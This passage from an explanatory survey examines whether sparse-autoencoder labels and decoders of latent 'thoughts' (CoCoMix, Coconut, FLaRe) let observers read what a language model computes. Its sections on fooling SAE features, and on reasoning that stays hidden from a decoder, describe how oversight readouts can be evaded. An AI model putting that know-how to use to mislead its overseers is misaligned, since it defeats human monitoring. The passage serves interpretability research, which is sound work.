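Thousands of features are too many for people to label by hand, so a language model usually does it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, a language model receives ten documents in which a feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and ten in which it isn't. The model then has to describe what the feature responds to. The prompt also includes an instruction to look at the words before the marked tokens, because the feature may depend on them.

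Researchers check a label by asking a model to predict from it when the feature will be active. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave a model each label with 100 new texts, half of which activated the feature. For an ordinary SAE on a Gemma model, 90% of the predictions were right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured a similar score of 84% for another widely used Gemma SAE.

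If the 90% figure also applied to each active feature in CoCoMix, about three of the 32 labels at each token would be wrong, and the four highest would all be correct about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). That may be accurate enough to tell what a passage is about, but an observer who bases a conclusion on a single label should first look at examples of the feature's activity.

A feature's absence is harder to interpret. Suppose a feature is active in 100 out of 10,000 texts, and its label correctly predicts whether the feature is active for 90% of the active texts and 90% of the inactive ones. The label fits 90 active texts and 990 inactive ones, so only about 8% of the texts that fit the label activate the feature. The model may therefore well be computing a remainder even if "remainders" is missing from the list.

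Gao and colleagues describe a real case of this problem. A feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every use of "stop" got a high score under an earlier scoring method. They warn that such labels create an illusion of interpretability, which gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. They also tried describing features by short word patterns. For one feature, 97% of the pattern's matches were correct, and they covered 56% of the feature's activity. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%.

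Newer tests are stricter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) bases each label on weak as well as strong activations, and has two language models test each other's labels. Some of its test texts activate a similar feature but not the labelled one, which should expose labels that are too broad.

Different labellers can also give the same feature completely different labels. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, has two automatic labels for a feature at layer 6 of GPT-2, the layer that CoCoMix uses, though the feature comes from a different SAE. One label describes the feature as responding to titles that start with the letter K, and the other to markers at the end of a text, so at least one must be seriously incomplete. For a nearby feature in the same SAE as the first, the two labels broadly agree on names and titles from films, books and the like. Neuronpedia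 has no label for a layer 8 feature from the same family of OpenAI SAEs as CoCoMix's.

### Can a good label score be misleading?

A high label score shows that a feature has a pattern someone can describe, but the model may not compute with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with some parts tied to random values. In one version, each feature's direction starts at random and can move only a limited distance during training. Its labels scored 88%, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE.

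The features in this version were only partly random, because the rule kept the cosine similarity between a direction and its starting point at 0.8 or more, which leaves 36% of its squared length free to change (1 − 0.8²). A stricter version, in which random values determined what activates each feature, did much worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 70%, so learning does improve the labels. But the score barely differs between fully trained directions and ones that stay close to a random start, so it is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

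The partly random SAEs also did as well as ordinary ones in a test of targeted edits. A successful edit might make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its output that Parisians speak French. The same doubt therefore applies to steering results. The site-address feature may be useful for identifying or steering text without being a unit that either model uses in its computation.

A language model's true features are unknown, so nobody can settle this by comparing SAE features with them. Korznikov and colleagues instead made artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of SAE they tried recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they accounted for 71% of the variation in the states. The TopK type, which CoCoMix uses, recovered the most, at 43%. All four types found mostly the common features. If this carries over to language,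 CoCoMix has a better SAE than most, but its list is likely to lack rare and specific features. Chanin points out that label scores can't be checked this way, because artificial features have no meaning in words.

### What reconstruction leaves out

An SAE also loses part of every hidden state, such as the 0.4 for "remainders" in the toy example. To measure how much the lost part matters, researchers replace a model's hidden states with the rebuilt ones and check how well the model still predicts text. Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 using an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

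The same result looks excellent on a more common measure, which compares the damage with that from setting the hidden states to zero. By this measure, the SAE preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. Setting the hidden states to zero almost destroys a model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports the same kind of figure for SAEs on the smallest GPT-2. An SAE with 768 features recovered 91.5% of the loss, and one with 98,304 recovered 98.0%. The last doubling in size added only 0.2 percentage points, so making the SAE bigger recovers what is missing only slowly.

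These losses limit what an observer can see, but they don't make the student less capable, because CoCoMix doesn't run on rebuilt states. Anything the SAE fails to capture in GPT-2 can't become a target for the student, so it never appears in the list. As the 2025 title implies, there is also no single correct set of features, and an SAE of a different size would have given CoCoMix a different list.

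### Changing one word

SAE features can also change when a text's meaning barely changes. Li, Srinivas and colleagues studied this in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, presented at EACL in March 2026). They used a search algorithm to find which single-token replacement or addition in a short prompt changed the features most. They tested SAEs on two Gemma models and a Llama model, and compared the most active features before and after the edit.

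Changing one token left the prompt with only about 20–30% of its original top features. When Li and colleagues instead searched for changes that would make the prompt imitate an unrelated one, its overlap with that prompt's features nearly doubled. They could also switch individual features on or off, succeeding with over 60% of the features they selected, and with about 90% when switching features off. They consistently failed only when trying to activate the lowest-scoring features, many of which probably never activate on any text.

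The models themselves seemed much less affected. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect a prompt's general subject from the model's hidden state, for example whether a news headline was about business. After the attack, the classifier missed the subject at most 4.5 percentage points more often, and usually less. The SAE's description of the model could therefore change a great deal while the model still represented the same general subject.

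Some of the change in features may be legitimate, though. One token is a large share of a prompt with 10 to 20 tokens, and the search could choose any token, including one that adds a new topic. The classifier checked only one broad property of each prompt, so it would not detect this. The synonym test, in which a language model replaced one word with a synonym, avoids most of this problem. On average, about 30% of the top features changed. The features that Li and colleagues were tracking never switched on or off, so strongly active features may be fairly stable while weaker ones are less so.

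An observer of CoCoMix should therefore trust the strongest features more than the rest of the 32. But nobody has run these attacks on CoCoMix. The features in the study came from an ordinary SAE, which sits outside the model, so a misleading feature doesn't affect the output. In CoCoMix, changing a feature also changes the inserted vector that the later layers receive. An attacker who wanted to fool the observer without changing the answer would need the later layers to ignore that change. They might, since they still have access to the original hidden state.

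### Labels on reasoning tasks

Nobody appears to have tested CoCoMix's labels on a reasoning task. Tack and colleagues used benchmarks that don't check the labels or provide intermediate steps to compare them with. They also pretrained models on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, but only to see whether GPT-2's features still helped on a different kind of text. In the abstract of the version they presented in 2026, they repeat that the features give a transparent way to guide the model's "internal reasoning process". The steering examples are about tickets and website addresses, so they don't support a claim about reasoning.

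Evidence from other models suggests caution. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning features in Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek models. In each setting, they selected the 100 features that best distinguished written reasoning from ordinary web text. They then added to ordinary text a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature. Depending on the setting, 45% to 90% of the features became more active, counting small effects. In the main results, 23% to 66% showed a large effect. Such features probably respond to words like "wait" or "therefore" more than to the reasoning around them.

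For each of 248 features that passed this test, Ma and colleagues had a language model try up to ten times to write counterexamples, which were either non-reasoning text that activated the feature or paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the 248 met the study's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

These criteria are strict because a feature has to survive every paraphrase that preserves the reasoning. Many useful features for ordinary topics might also fail after ten determined attempts to break them. Ma and colleagues also say that their results apply to individual features. A model could spread a reasoning step across many features, none of which would pass alone.

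*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) offers evidence that a set of features can carry much of the information that determines an answer, even if no single label describes the reasoning. It applies one SAE to a model both when the model answers directly and when it writes a chain of thought, then identifies the features common to both. Transferring only these shared features largely reproduced the original answer.

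CoCoMix would suit this kind of experiment because its features are already separate numbers that later layers receive. An experimenter could have a model solve the baker's problem in writing and set "remainders" to zero just before it writes 16, then do the same with other features of similar strength. If only "remainders" changed the answer, the label would describe something the model used. If the answer changed only when several features were removed together, the experimenter would have to interpret them as a group. If the answer never changed, the model would probably be relying on its ordinary hidden states.

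### The case for SAE features

Researchers who report these problems mostly don't want to abandon SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues criticize how people evaluate SAEs, and suggest that a new design should have to clearly outperform their partly random versions. Li and colleagues hope their attacks will help others identify and filter out unreliable features.

*Position* (2025) defends SAEs more broadly. It argues that most of the negative results come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect it or steer with it. Simple methods such as a trained classifier or a well-written prompt often do better on those tasks. SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on a news headline.

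This fair distinction suggests a sensible use for CoCoMix's list. An observer who sees "aggressive tone" at an unexpected point in a harmless-looking answer knows where to look, even if the label turns out to be wrong. However, checking a reasoning step usually involves a known concept. Someone checking whether the model added or subtracted the 20 rolls would do better to read the equation it wrote.

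## Does a readable state limit what a model can compute?

CoCoMix adds labelled features to a model but leaves its ordinary hidden states unconstrained. Making the hidden states themselves readable could limit the model more. Hao and colleagues argue that a model that reasons in words has to choose one next step at a time, while a continuous thought can represent several possible next steps at once. If they are right, a model whose every state decodes to one sentence will plan less well than one with unconstrained hidden states.

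### The argument and its premises

The argument needs five claims:

1. In some problems, a model can't tell which next step is right until it has looked further ahead.
2. A state that has to decode to one sentence can hold only one next step.
3. A free hidden state can hold several, which researchers call superposition.
4. Training leads models to use their hidden states in this way.
5. Models that do so solve more problems, or need fewer steps.

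Hao and colleagues offer some evidence for the first claim. On ProsQA, their model with written reasoning often followed a path to the wrong category or invented a fact when it reached a dead end. In one example it wrote "Every yumpus is a rempus", which the question does not state. Coconut made fewer such errors when it produced more continuous thoughts before writing anything. It also judged categories near a dead end more accurately, so Hao and colleagues argue that delaying the choice helps.

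A single sentence can keep two options open, as in "Alex is a lempus or a grimpus", so the claim that sentences force a model to commit to one option is the weakest. The written chains in ProsQA contain one category per step because the training data gives only a correct path. The model was never trained to list alternatives or back out of a dead end, so its errors come at least partly from its training examples rather than from the use of words.

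### Searching a graph with one vector

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved mathematically that a free state can hold several steps when solving graph reachability problems. Each problem consists of points joined by one-way links, a starting point, and two candidates, exactly one of which can be reached from the start. ProsQA poses the same kind of problem in words.

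Suppose Alex is an A and a B, every A is a C, every B is a D, every D is an E, and every F is a G. Is Alex an E or a G? A model that writes one category at a time might choose A, continue to C, and get stuck. In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, the model doesn't have to choose. If *V*ₖ is the set of points within *k* links of the start, and *e*(*v*) is the embedding of point *v*, the *k*-th continuous thought is

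*t*ₖ = (1/√|*V*ₖ|) · Σ *e*(*v*), summed over every *v* in *V*ₖ

where |*V*ₖ| is the number of points in the set.

| Thought | Points it holds | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Alex | 1 |
| First | Alex, A, B | 0.58 |
| Second | Alex, A, B, C, D | 0.45 |
| Third | Alex, A, B, C, D, E | 0.41 |

Two transformer layers are enough to compute each row from the previous one. The first layer collects the two ends of each link in one place. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link whose starting point it holds and adds the points at the other end. A final filter removes weak traces of other points and makes the remaining weights equal. The model then compares the two candidates' weights in the third thought. E has a weight of 0.41 and G has none, so the answer is E.

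The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It assumes that all token embeddings are at right angles to each other, which requires at least as many dimensions as tokens. GPT-2 doesn't meet this condition because it has far more tokens than dimensions. The number of thoughts must also exceed the graph's diameter, which is the greatest number of links needed to get between any two connected points.

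With written reasoning, the best known method for a fixed-depth transformer takes on the order of *n*² steps on a graph with *n* points. Nobody has proved that this many steps are necessary, and Zhu and colleagues leave that question to future work. They also cite a proof that a transformer can solve the problem without intermediate steps if its depth grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. This may be why the twelve-layer GPT-2 can solve ProsQA puzzles without its continuous thoughts.

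The construction also shows that a superposition can be readable. Because the embeddings are at right angles, the dot product of the second thought with each embedding is 0.45 for Alex, A, B, C and D, and 0 for everything else. Vocabulary projection would therefore list exactly the points in the superposition without losing any information, though the readout would have to print a list instead of a sentence.

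Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on a version of ProsQA in which each category has its own token. It solved nearly every problem with continuous thoughts. With written reasoning, the same model solved about 75% and a twelve-layer model solved 83%; guessing would give 50%. The thoughts were closer to the embeddings of reachable categories than to others, as the theory predicts, but the weights were far from equal. The search had narrowed by the fourth thought, when links on the correct path received an average attention score of 2.23, compared with 0.29 for all links from reachable points. A second paper, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), analyses how training can produce such states on the same task.

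### Fewer steps or more problems?

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, treat a problem as a network of small calculations arranged in levels. Written reasoning can work through the network one calculation at a time, so the number of steps grows with the network's size. Latent reasoning can do all the calculations on a level at once, so the number of steps grows only with the network's depth, which is its number of levels. Adding eight numbers in pairs, for example, takes seven additions on three levels, and adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions on ten levels.

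The saving requires a latent model large enough to hold a whole level at once. In the construction by Xu and Sato, the model's parameter count grows with the size of the network, and they allow a different model for each input length.

They also prove a limit on written reasoning. TCᵏ is the class of problems that circuits of moderate size can solve with a depth of about (log *n*)ᵏ for an input of length *n*. Latent reasoning with (log *n*)ᵏ steps can solve exactly these problems, while written reasoning with the same number of steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. Latent reasoning can therefore solve more problems in the same number of steps if TCᵏ is larger than TCᵏ⁻¹, which is a standard but unproved assumption.

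A model that reasons in words can still solve these problems, but it may need a much longer chain. According to an earlier theorem that Xu and Sato build on, written reasoning can evaluate any circuit of moderate size, given about as many steps as the circuit has gates.

Written reasoning has the advantage over latent reasoning on problems that call for random choices. A model that writes its reasoning can pick tokens at random as it goes, so it can estimate how many solutions a puzzle has by trying random candidates, or choose fairly among the solutions. Latent reasoning, as Xu and Sato define it, involves no random choices until the model produces an output token. They prove that written reasoning can approximate some counts that latent reasoning cannot, assuming that some counting problems have an efficient randomised method but no efficient deterministic one.

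That assumption is open to doubt, because many complexity theorists believe that randomness can be removed from any efficient algorithm. If they are right, these counting problems have efficient deterministic methods too. The advantage also comes from randomness rather than from words, so the proof doesn't apply to a diffusion LCM, which starts every sentence from fresh noise. Xu and Sato name diffusion language models as a type that combines parallel computation with randomness.

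The researchers ran their experiments on a looped transformer, which feeds its whole output back through the same layers, because they found it easier to train than Coconut. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Latent, 4 loops | Latent, 8 loops | Written, 8 steps | Written, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining a sequence of operations | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 100.0 |
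| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 82.5 |
| Edits needed to turn one string into another | 72.9 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 94.8 |

With eight steps each, latent reasoning outperforms written reasoning in every row. With 64 steps, written reasoning matches or outperforms eight latent loops on everything except arithmetic. A loop takes much more computation than a written step because it recomputes the whole sequence, but Xu and Sato argue that the two take a similar amount of time because hardware can do that work in parallel.

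### Do trained models use superposition?

These proofs concern what a model could do. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for superposition in trained models, starting with Soft Thinking, which feeds a model a weighted average of token embeddings instead of a single token's embedding. If the model gives "9" a 60% probability and "180" a 40% probability, the next input is 0.6 · *e*(9) + 0.4 · *e*(180). Soft Thinking needs no extra training, so it tests whether an ordinary model can use a mixture.

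Researchers studying Soft Thinking replaced individual mixtures of token embeddings with the embedding of the most likely token and compared the resulting hidden states. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the cosine similarity averaged 0.996. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* cites their study to support the claim that a thought fed back as an embedding often behaves like its nearest token. The measurement supports the claim for Soft Thinking, but it doesn't cover Coconut, which feeds back a hidden state and is trained to use it.

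Even Soft Thinking's mixtures contained little information beyond their top token. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, roughly that of a 95–5 split between two tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore also gave Pythia-1B, an ordinary language model, equal mixtures of random tokens. Its predictions became much more certain in the last layers, whereas those of an untrained copy stayed uncertain. The effect grew gradually during pretraining. They conclude that learning to predict tokens teaches a model to settle on one. However, traces of the other tokens in the mixture could remain in directions that don't affect the model's next word, so a confident prediction doesn't prove that the model has lost them.

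For Coconut, they compared pretrained models with small ones trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Written reasoning | Coconut | Coconut, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, pretrained | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 layers, from scratch | – | 94.5 | 13.8 |
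| 12 layers, from scratch | – | 91.2 | 34.1 |

In the pretrained Coconut models, the final answer was the most likely category from the first thought onwards. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues believe that these models find the answer in a single pass and then copy it from thought to thought. The models trained from scratch gave the most weight to the correct next category but still gave substantial weight to the alternatives, as expected under superposition. Their accuracy also depended on the thoughts, falling to 13.8% and 34.1% without them. Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, so removing the thoughts probably also disrupted the output format, and the drop overstates how much reasoning the thoughts contain.

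Width mattered more than depth in models with about 15 million parameters. A model with two layers and 768 dimensions scored 96.0%, while one with twelve layers and 320 dimensions scored 72.4%, or 70.0% without its thoughts. This fits the theory by Zhu and colleagues, in which a thought needs a separate direction for each point. A model with 768 dimensions has enough room to give each of forty tokens its own direction, but not each token in a full vocabulary.

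Training can lead a model to use superposition, but so far the only good evidence for this comes from small models on an artificial task. The pretrained Coconut models score at least as well without superposition, so their scores can't show that giving it up would make a model worse at planning.

### Why an LCM has to choose

Base-LCM's averaged predictions suggest that mixing possible next steps is a fault in an LCM. Diffusion lets the model settle on one continuation. On Barrault and colleagues' story-writing test, the Two-Tower diffusion model had a ROUGE-L score of 33.64, compared with 23.69 for Base-LCM.

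The contrast with Coconut has two causes. First, a Coconut model can put off a decision until the answer because it never shows its thoughts to the user, whereas each LCM vector represents a sentence of the text, so the LCM must choose one continuation as it writes. Second, in the graph construction, the sum of two embeddings still identifies both because all embeddings are at right angles. A space with 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 such directions, far fewer than the number of sentences, so the average of two sentence vectors may lie close to the vector of a third sentence.

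An LCM could still handle several options by predicting a sentence that names them all, or by comparing them in its denoiser's hidden states before it outputs a vector. But if it passes a mixture of the options to the next step, SONAR's decoder won't reliably list them.

### How each design performed

The original results don't show the pattern we might expect if readability greatly limited what a model can compute: the designs with readable states falling short of their baselines, and Coconut beating its own.

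| Design | Test | Design's score | Baseline's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCM, 1.6B | Stories, ROUGE-L | 33.64 | 34.88 (ordinary Llama-style model, 1.4B) |
| LCM, 1.6B | Stories, coherence | 0.938 | 0.984 (same model) |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | GSM8k | 34.1% | 42.9% (written chain of thought) |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | ProsQA | 97.0% | 77.5% (written chain of thought) |
| CoCoMix, 1.38B | Average of five benchmarks | 49.7% | 48.7% (ordinary pretraining) |

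The LCM comparison is fairly well controlled because both models trained on the same data. The LCM scored slightly lower, by 1.24 ROUGE-L points, which is about an eighth of what diffusion gained over Base-LCM. Results for the 7-billion-parameter LCM are mixed. On very short news summaries it scored 23.71, ahead of the best ordinary model's 21.22, but it scored only 0.284 on an automatic measure of whether summaries capture the main ideas, compared with 0.621 for Mistral-7B. Summarising documents of about 5,000 words in 5% of their length, it scored 26.88 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.67. Barrault and colleagues note that their model's training data contained few long documents.

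Coconut is less accurate than written reasoning on mathematics, where its thoughts matter most. It is more accurate on ProsQA, but a version that replaces the thoughts with identical pause tokens does about as well there, and a method that gradually removes written steps without replacing them reached 98.2%. Coconut's real advantage in these tests is that it generates fewer tokens, averaging 8.2 per GSM8k problem, including its thoughts, compared with 25.0 for written reasoning.

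CoCoMix slightly outperforms its baseline and needs 21.5% fewer training tokens to match it. Any saving in computation is smaller, since Tack and colleagues note that the inserted vectors increase the computation needed for each token. These results are weak evidence about whether a readable state limits what a model can compute, because CoCoMix keeps all of its ordinary hidden states.

These are all small models from 2024 and early 2025. More recent latent methods have closed much of the gap in mathematics. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* introduces FLaRe, which turns random noise into a short block of vectors and generates its answer from that block. The paper compares FLaRe on GSM8k with several other methods, including KaVa, which is trained on the stored attention data of a model that reasons in writing.

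| Base model | No reasoning | Coconut | CODI | KaVa | FLaRe | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 39.1 | 46.9 | 53.8 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.0 | 36.1 | 55.6 | 56.5 | 59.1 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.2 | 45.3 | 59.5 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 72.4 |

At the two smaller sizes, Coconut scores only about one point higher than a model with no reasoning. In a separate speed test on the 1B model, FLaRe reached 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning and was 3.9 times as fast. Part of FLaRe's lead over other latent methods comes from extra training questions and solutions. On a version of the test with larger numbers, the 3B model scored 15.2% with FLaRe and 20.8% with written reasoning, so the gap may widen on harder problems.

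The comparison only covers models of up to 3 billion parameters and has no results for looped models, so it doesn't show how far latent reasoning can go. The 8-billion-parameter Coconut model that Chang and colleagues tested solved 50.4% of GSM8k, which suggests that size alone does not make up for the method's weaknesses. Leading models that reason in writing had largely solved this benchmark well before 2026.

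### A trade-off, or only different projects?

The results mostly reflect differences between projects. None of the original papers varied readability while keeping everything else fixed. The LCM's small deficit could come from details that SONAR loses, from limited training on long texts, or from the difficulty of predicting vectors. Coconut has the least readable states of the three and falls well short of written reasoning on mathematics.

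FLaRe is further evidence against a general trade-off because it outperforms Coconut at every size even though a decoder can turn its vectors back into written steps. The flow-matching paper compares 66 versions of the encoder and decoder. How exactly a version could reconstruct written steps had almost no correlation (−0.12) with how often the thoughts generated in its space decoded to a correct answer, so a more exact readout neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt.

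The best-supported limitation is that a model that has to write down one intermediate result at a time will need more steps on problems with many independent parts. Both the theory and the experiments with looped transformers support this. In practice, the number of extra steps may be small for tasks whose steps depend on each other, such as most grade-school word problems, because little of the work can be done in parallel.

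The small models trained from scratch would allow a direct test, because they do seem to use superposition. An experimenter could train three versions with the same width and number of steps. The first would use free continuous thoughts, the second would replace each thought with its nearest token, and the third would replace each thought with an equal mixture of its five most likely tokens. If only the second did worse, the drop in performance would come from forcing the model to choose one token, and a readable list of candidates would avoid it. If the third also did worse, the free thoughts would contain something useful that such a list leaves out.

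## Can a model reason in vectors and still come with a decoder?

Coconut has no decoder like SONAR's because its training never pairs a thought with a text. Several later designs provide such pairs, so that a model can compute in vectors and an observer can read those vectors as text.

### Turning a written solution into a code

FLaRe, which researchers at Samsung AI Cambridge published in October 2026, has the most detailed tests. They explain in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* that they built the decoder before the reasoning model.

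The decoder is half of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress data into a code and restore it. An ordinary autoencoder gives each text one exact code. In a variational one, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code, and training picks a random point nearby:

*z* = μ + σ · ε

where ε is random noise. The decoder has to reproduce the text from *z*, so it learns to give the same text for a whole region of codes. The loss is

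*L* = −log *p*(text | *z*) + β · KL

The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal one. It penalizes the encoder for shrinking σ toward zero and for scattering its codes far apart. In FLaRe, the term's weight, β, is only 0.00001, so most of the smoothing comes from deliberate corruption during training.

The encoder, based on Llama 3.2 1B, turns a solution written in bare equations into eight vectors of 512 numbers. Training replaces 30% of its input tokens with random ones, adds noise to half of the codes and drops parts of them. In one comparison, this damage lowered exact reconstruction from 99.8% to 96.8%. But when a reasoning model was trained on the damaged codes, its thoughts decoded to the right answer 53.2% of the time, up from 49.4% without the damage. Without the damage, a thought close to the right code tended to keep the solution's plan but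 could decode to different numbers, much as happened with SONAR on "36 rolls" and "38 rolls".

Eight vectors are enough to reconstruct nearly all bare-equation solutions exactly, but fewer than half of those written in sentences. FLaRe's decoder can also write a solution in sentences, but only when it is given the question along with the vectors. The equations are therefore more reliable for an observer, because details in the sentences may come from the question rather than the vectors.

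FLaRe's direct predecessor, *LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gave each sentence of a solution its own block of vectors, so an observer could tell which vectors belonged to which step. FLaRe puts the whole solution in one block, which loses this correspondence but cuts the number of passes through the model from about 130 per problem to 40.

### Generating a thought from noise

The decoder then stays fixed while another copy of Llama 3.2 1B learns to generate codes from questions. The method, called flow matching, is close to the LCM's diffusion. Training again mixes a clean code with noise,

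*z*ₜ = (1 − *t*) · ε + *t* · *z*

but the model learns to predict *z* − ε, the direction from the noise to the code, instead of the clean code itself. Suppose a number is 1.0 in the code and −0.5 in the noise. At *t* = 0.2 the mixture is −0.2, and the correct prediction is 1.5. Moving at that rate for the remaining 0.8 takes the number to 1.0. For a new question, the model starts from pure noise and takes 20 small steps, each in the direction it predicts. It then writes an answer using the question and the finished thought.

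The model writes its answer without using the decoder, so each thought yields two answers, the model's own and the last number in the decoded solution. On GSM8K, the model's own answer is right 59.1% of the time and the decoded one 62.6%. With a single step instead of 20, the model's own answer is right 56.7% of the time and the decoded one 36.6%. So in the single-step setting, the model answered at least 20% of the problems correctly from a thought that decoded to a wrong answer.

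FLaRe's 3.9-fold speed-up over written reasoning came from a run with only two steps. The readability tests used 20 steps, at which FLaRe is slower than written reasoning. It takes 461 milliseconds per problem, or 959 with decoding, while written reasoning takes 267. Before its last stage of training, FLaRe's decoded answers were 58.2% correct after two steps, so two-step runs may be readable too, but the twin tests described below did not cover them.

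That last stage is self-training on 100,000 more questions that have answers but no solutions. The model generates eight thoughts for each question, the decoder turns them into equations, and those with the right final answer become new training targets. A second loss rewards thoughts that lead the model to write the right answer. Neither loss checks the intermediate steps. This training could reward useful content in the unread part of a vector, although the first loss also pulls thoughts towards codes that decode well.

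### Do the right intermediate results appear?

The reading test decodes each thought and checks whether every intermediate result of the reference solution and the final answer appear in the right order. The comparison includes PCCoT, which refines a group of continuous thoughts together over a few rounds, and a model that has six pause tokens instead of thoughts.

| Model | All results in order | Same test with random values |
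|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, after self-training | 48.6% | 0.1% |
| FLaRe, before self-training | 46.0% | 0.1% |
| CODI | 38.5% | 0.1% |
| Coconut | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| PCCoT | 7.8% | 0.2% |
| Pause tokens | 3.8% | 0.3% |

For the models without a decoder, the test takes the most likely token at each thought and accepts a number if its first token matches. FLaRe has to produce the complete number, so its lead over CODI is probably larger than the measured ten points.

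The 48.6% does not measure fidelity, because even a perfect decoder would fail this test whenever the model had reasoned wrongly or found a different valid solution. Of the decoded solutions, 37.4% end in a wrong answer, and at least 14% reach the right answer without listing all the reference results. The autoencoder's reconstruction score, about 99%, is closer to a measure of fidelity, but like SONAR's scores it comes from codes of real texts rather than codes that a model generated.

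### Twin problems

The twin test checks whether the answer depends on the thought. In one problem Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in 3 years. In the twin problem Ann is 8, so the answer changes from 21 to 19. The experimenters take the model's thought for the twin and insert it while the model answers the original question. An answer of 19 means the model used the inserted thought, and 21 means it relied on the question.

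| Model | Follows the thought | Gives another answer | Keeps the original answer | Follows, if it can solve both problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.2% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| FLaRe, before self-training | 39.7% | 51.6% | 8.7% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe, after self-training | 37.3% | 47.7% | 15.0% | 76.1% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 48.4% | 19.8% | 68.4% |
| PCCoT | 27.7% | 51.6% | 20.8% | 62.3% |
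| Coconut | 7.3% | 63.2% | 29.5% | 19.2% |

The low rates over all 824 pairs come largely from incorrect thoughts. When FLaRe gave neither answer, it had almost always also failed to solve the twin on its own. The last column is therefore the fairer test of whether FLaRe's answer depends on the thought. That column also shows that self-training made FLaRe less likely to follow a correct thought, even though it raised accuracy by 3.8 points.

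FLaRe often doesn't need its thought, either. With no thought, the self-trained model still solved 39.3% of the problems, about two thirds as many as usual. It solved 47.3% with an average thought, which has no information about the particular problem, but only 21.6% with a thought from another problem. So a misleading thought can make the model fail on problems it could solve from the question alone.

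Some twins also change an intermediate result, such as the brother's present age. For these, the flow-matching paper combines the two tests and measures how often the readout shows the twin's values, how often the answer follows the twin, and how often both happen.

| Model | Answer follows the twin | Readout shows the twin's values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, before self-training | 44.1% | 81.0% | 40.5% |
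| FLaRe, after self-training | 44.1% | 81.5% | 41.8% |
| CODI | 40.3% | 24.8% | 16.1% |
| PCCoT | 34.9% | 32.7% | 13.5% |
| Coconut | 8.9% | 44.7% | 6.4% |

CODI's answers follow the twin nearly as often as FLaRe's, but in most of those cases the readout doesn't show why. Coconut's thoughts often show the right numbers, but its answers don't depend on them. When FLaRe's answer follows the twin, its decoded thought shows the twin's values more than 90% of the time. This is the best evidence so far that a free-running vector model can have a decoder that shows something the model uses.

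### What could still be hidden

The twin test replaces the whole thought, including the final answer. The thought for Ann's twin represents something like 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 3 = 19, so a model that ignored the 16 and copied the 19 would pass every time. FLaRe's encoder makes a stricter test possible. An experimenter could encode a solution in which the first result is 14 but the last is still 19. An answer of 17 would show that the model had calculated from the 14, while an answer of 19 would mean it had probably copied the last result.

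Any information the decoder ignores moves with the rest of the thought, so the answer could also depend on it. The re-encoding test suggested for the LCM would check whether it does.

The decoder may also do some of the reasoning itself. It has three times as many parameters as the model whose vectors it decodes, and it can add 16 and 3 on its own. The flow-matching paper acknowledges that the decoder can turn an approximate thought into a well-formed solution, which would help explain why decoded answers are more accurate than the model's own. The decoder prints the steps in order, but all eight vectors develop together, so the model could compute 19 before 16 and the printed solution would look the same.

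### Decoders trained together with the reasoner

In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) train one model both to reason in vectors and to decode them into text. The model produces Coconut-style thoughts, and its training adds two losses. One is for writing the correct answer from the question and the thoughts, and the other is for writing the reference steps from the thoughts alone. Because the second task hides the question, the thoughts must carry enough information for an explanation. But the model can see the question when it answers, so it doesn't have to use the steps it has learned to explain.

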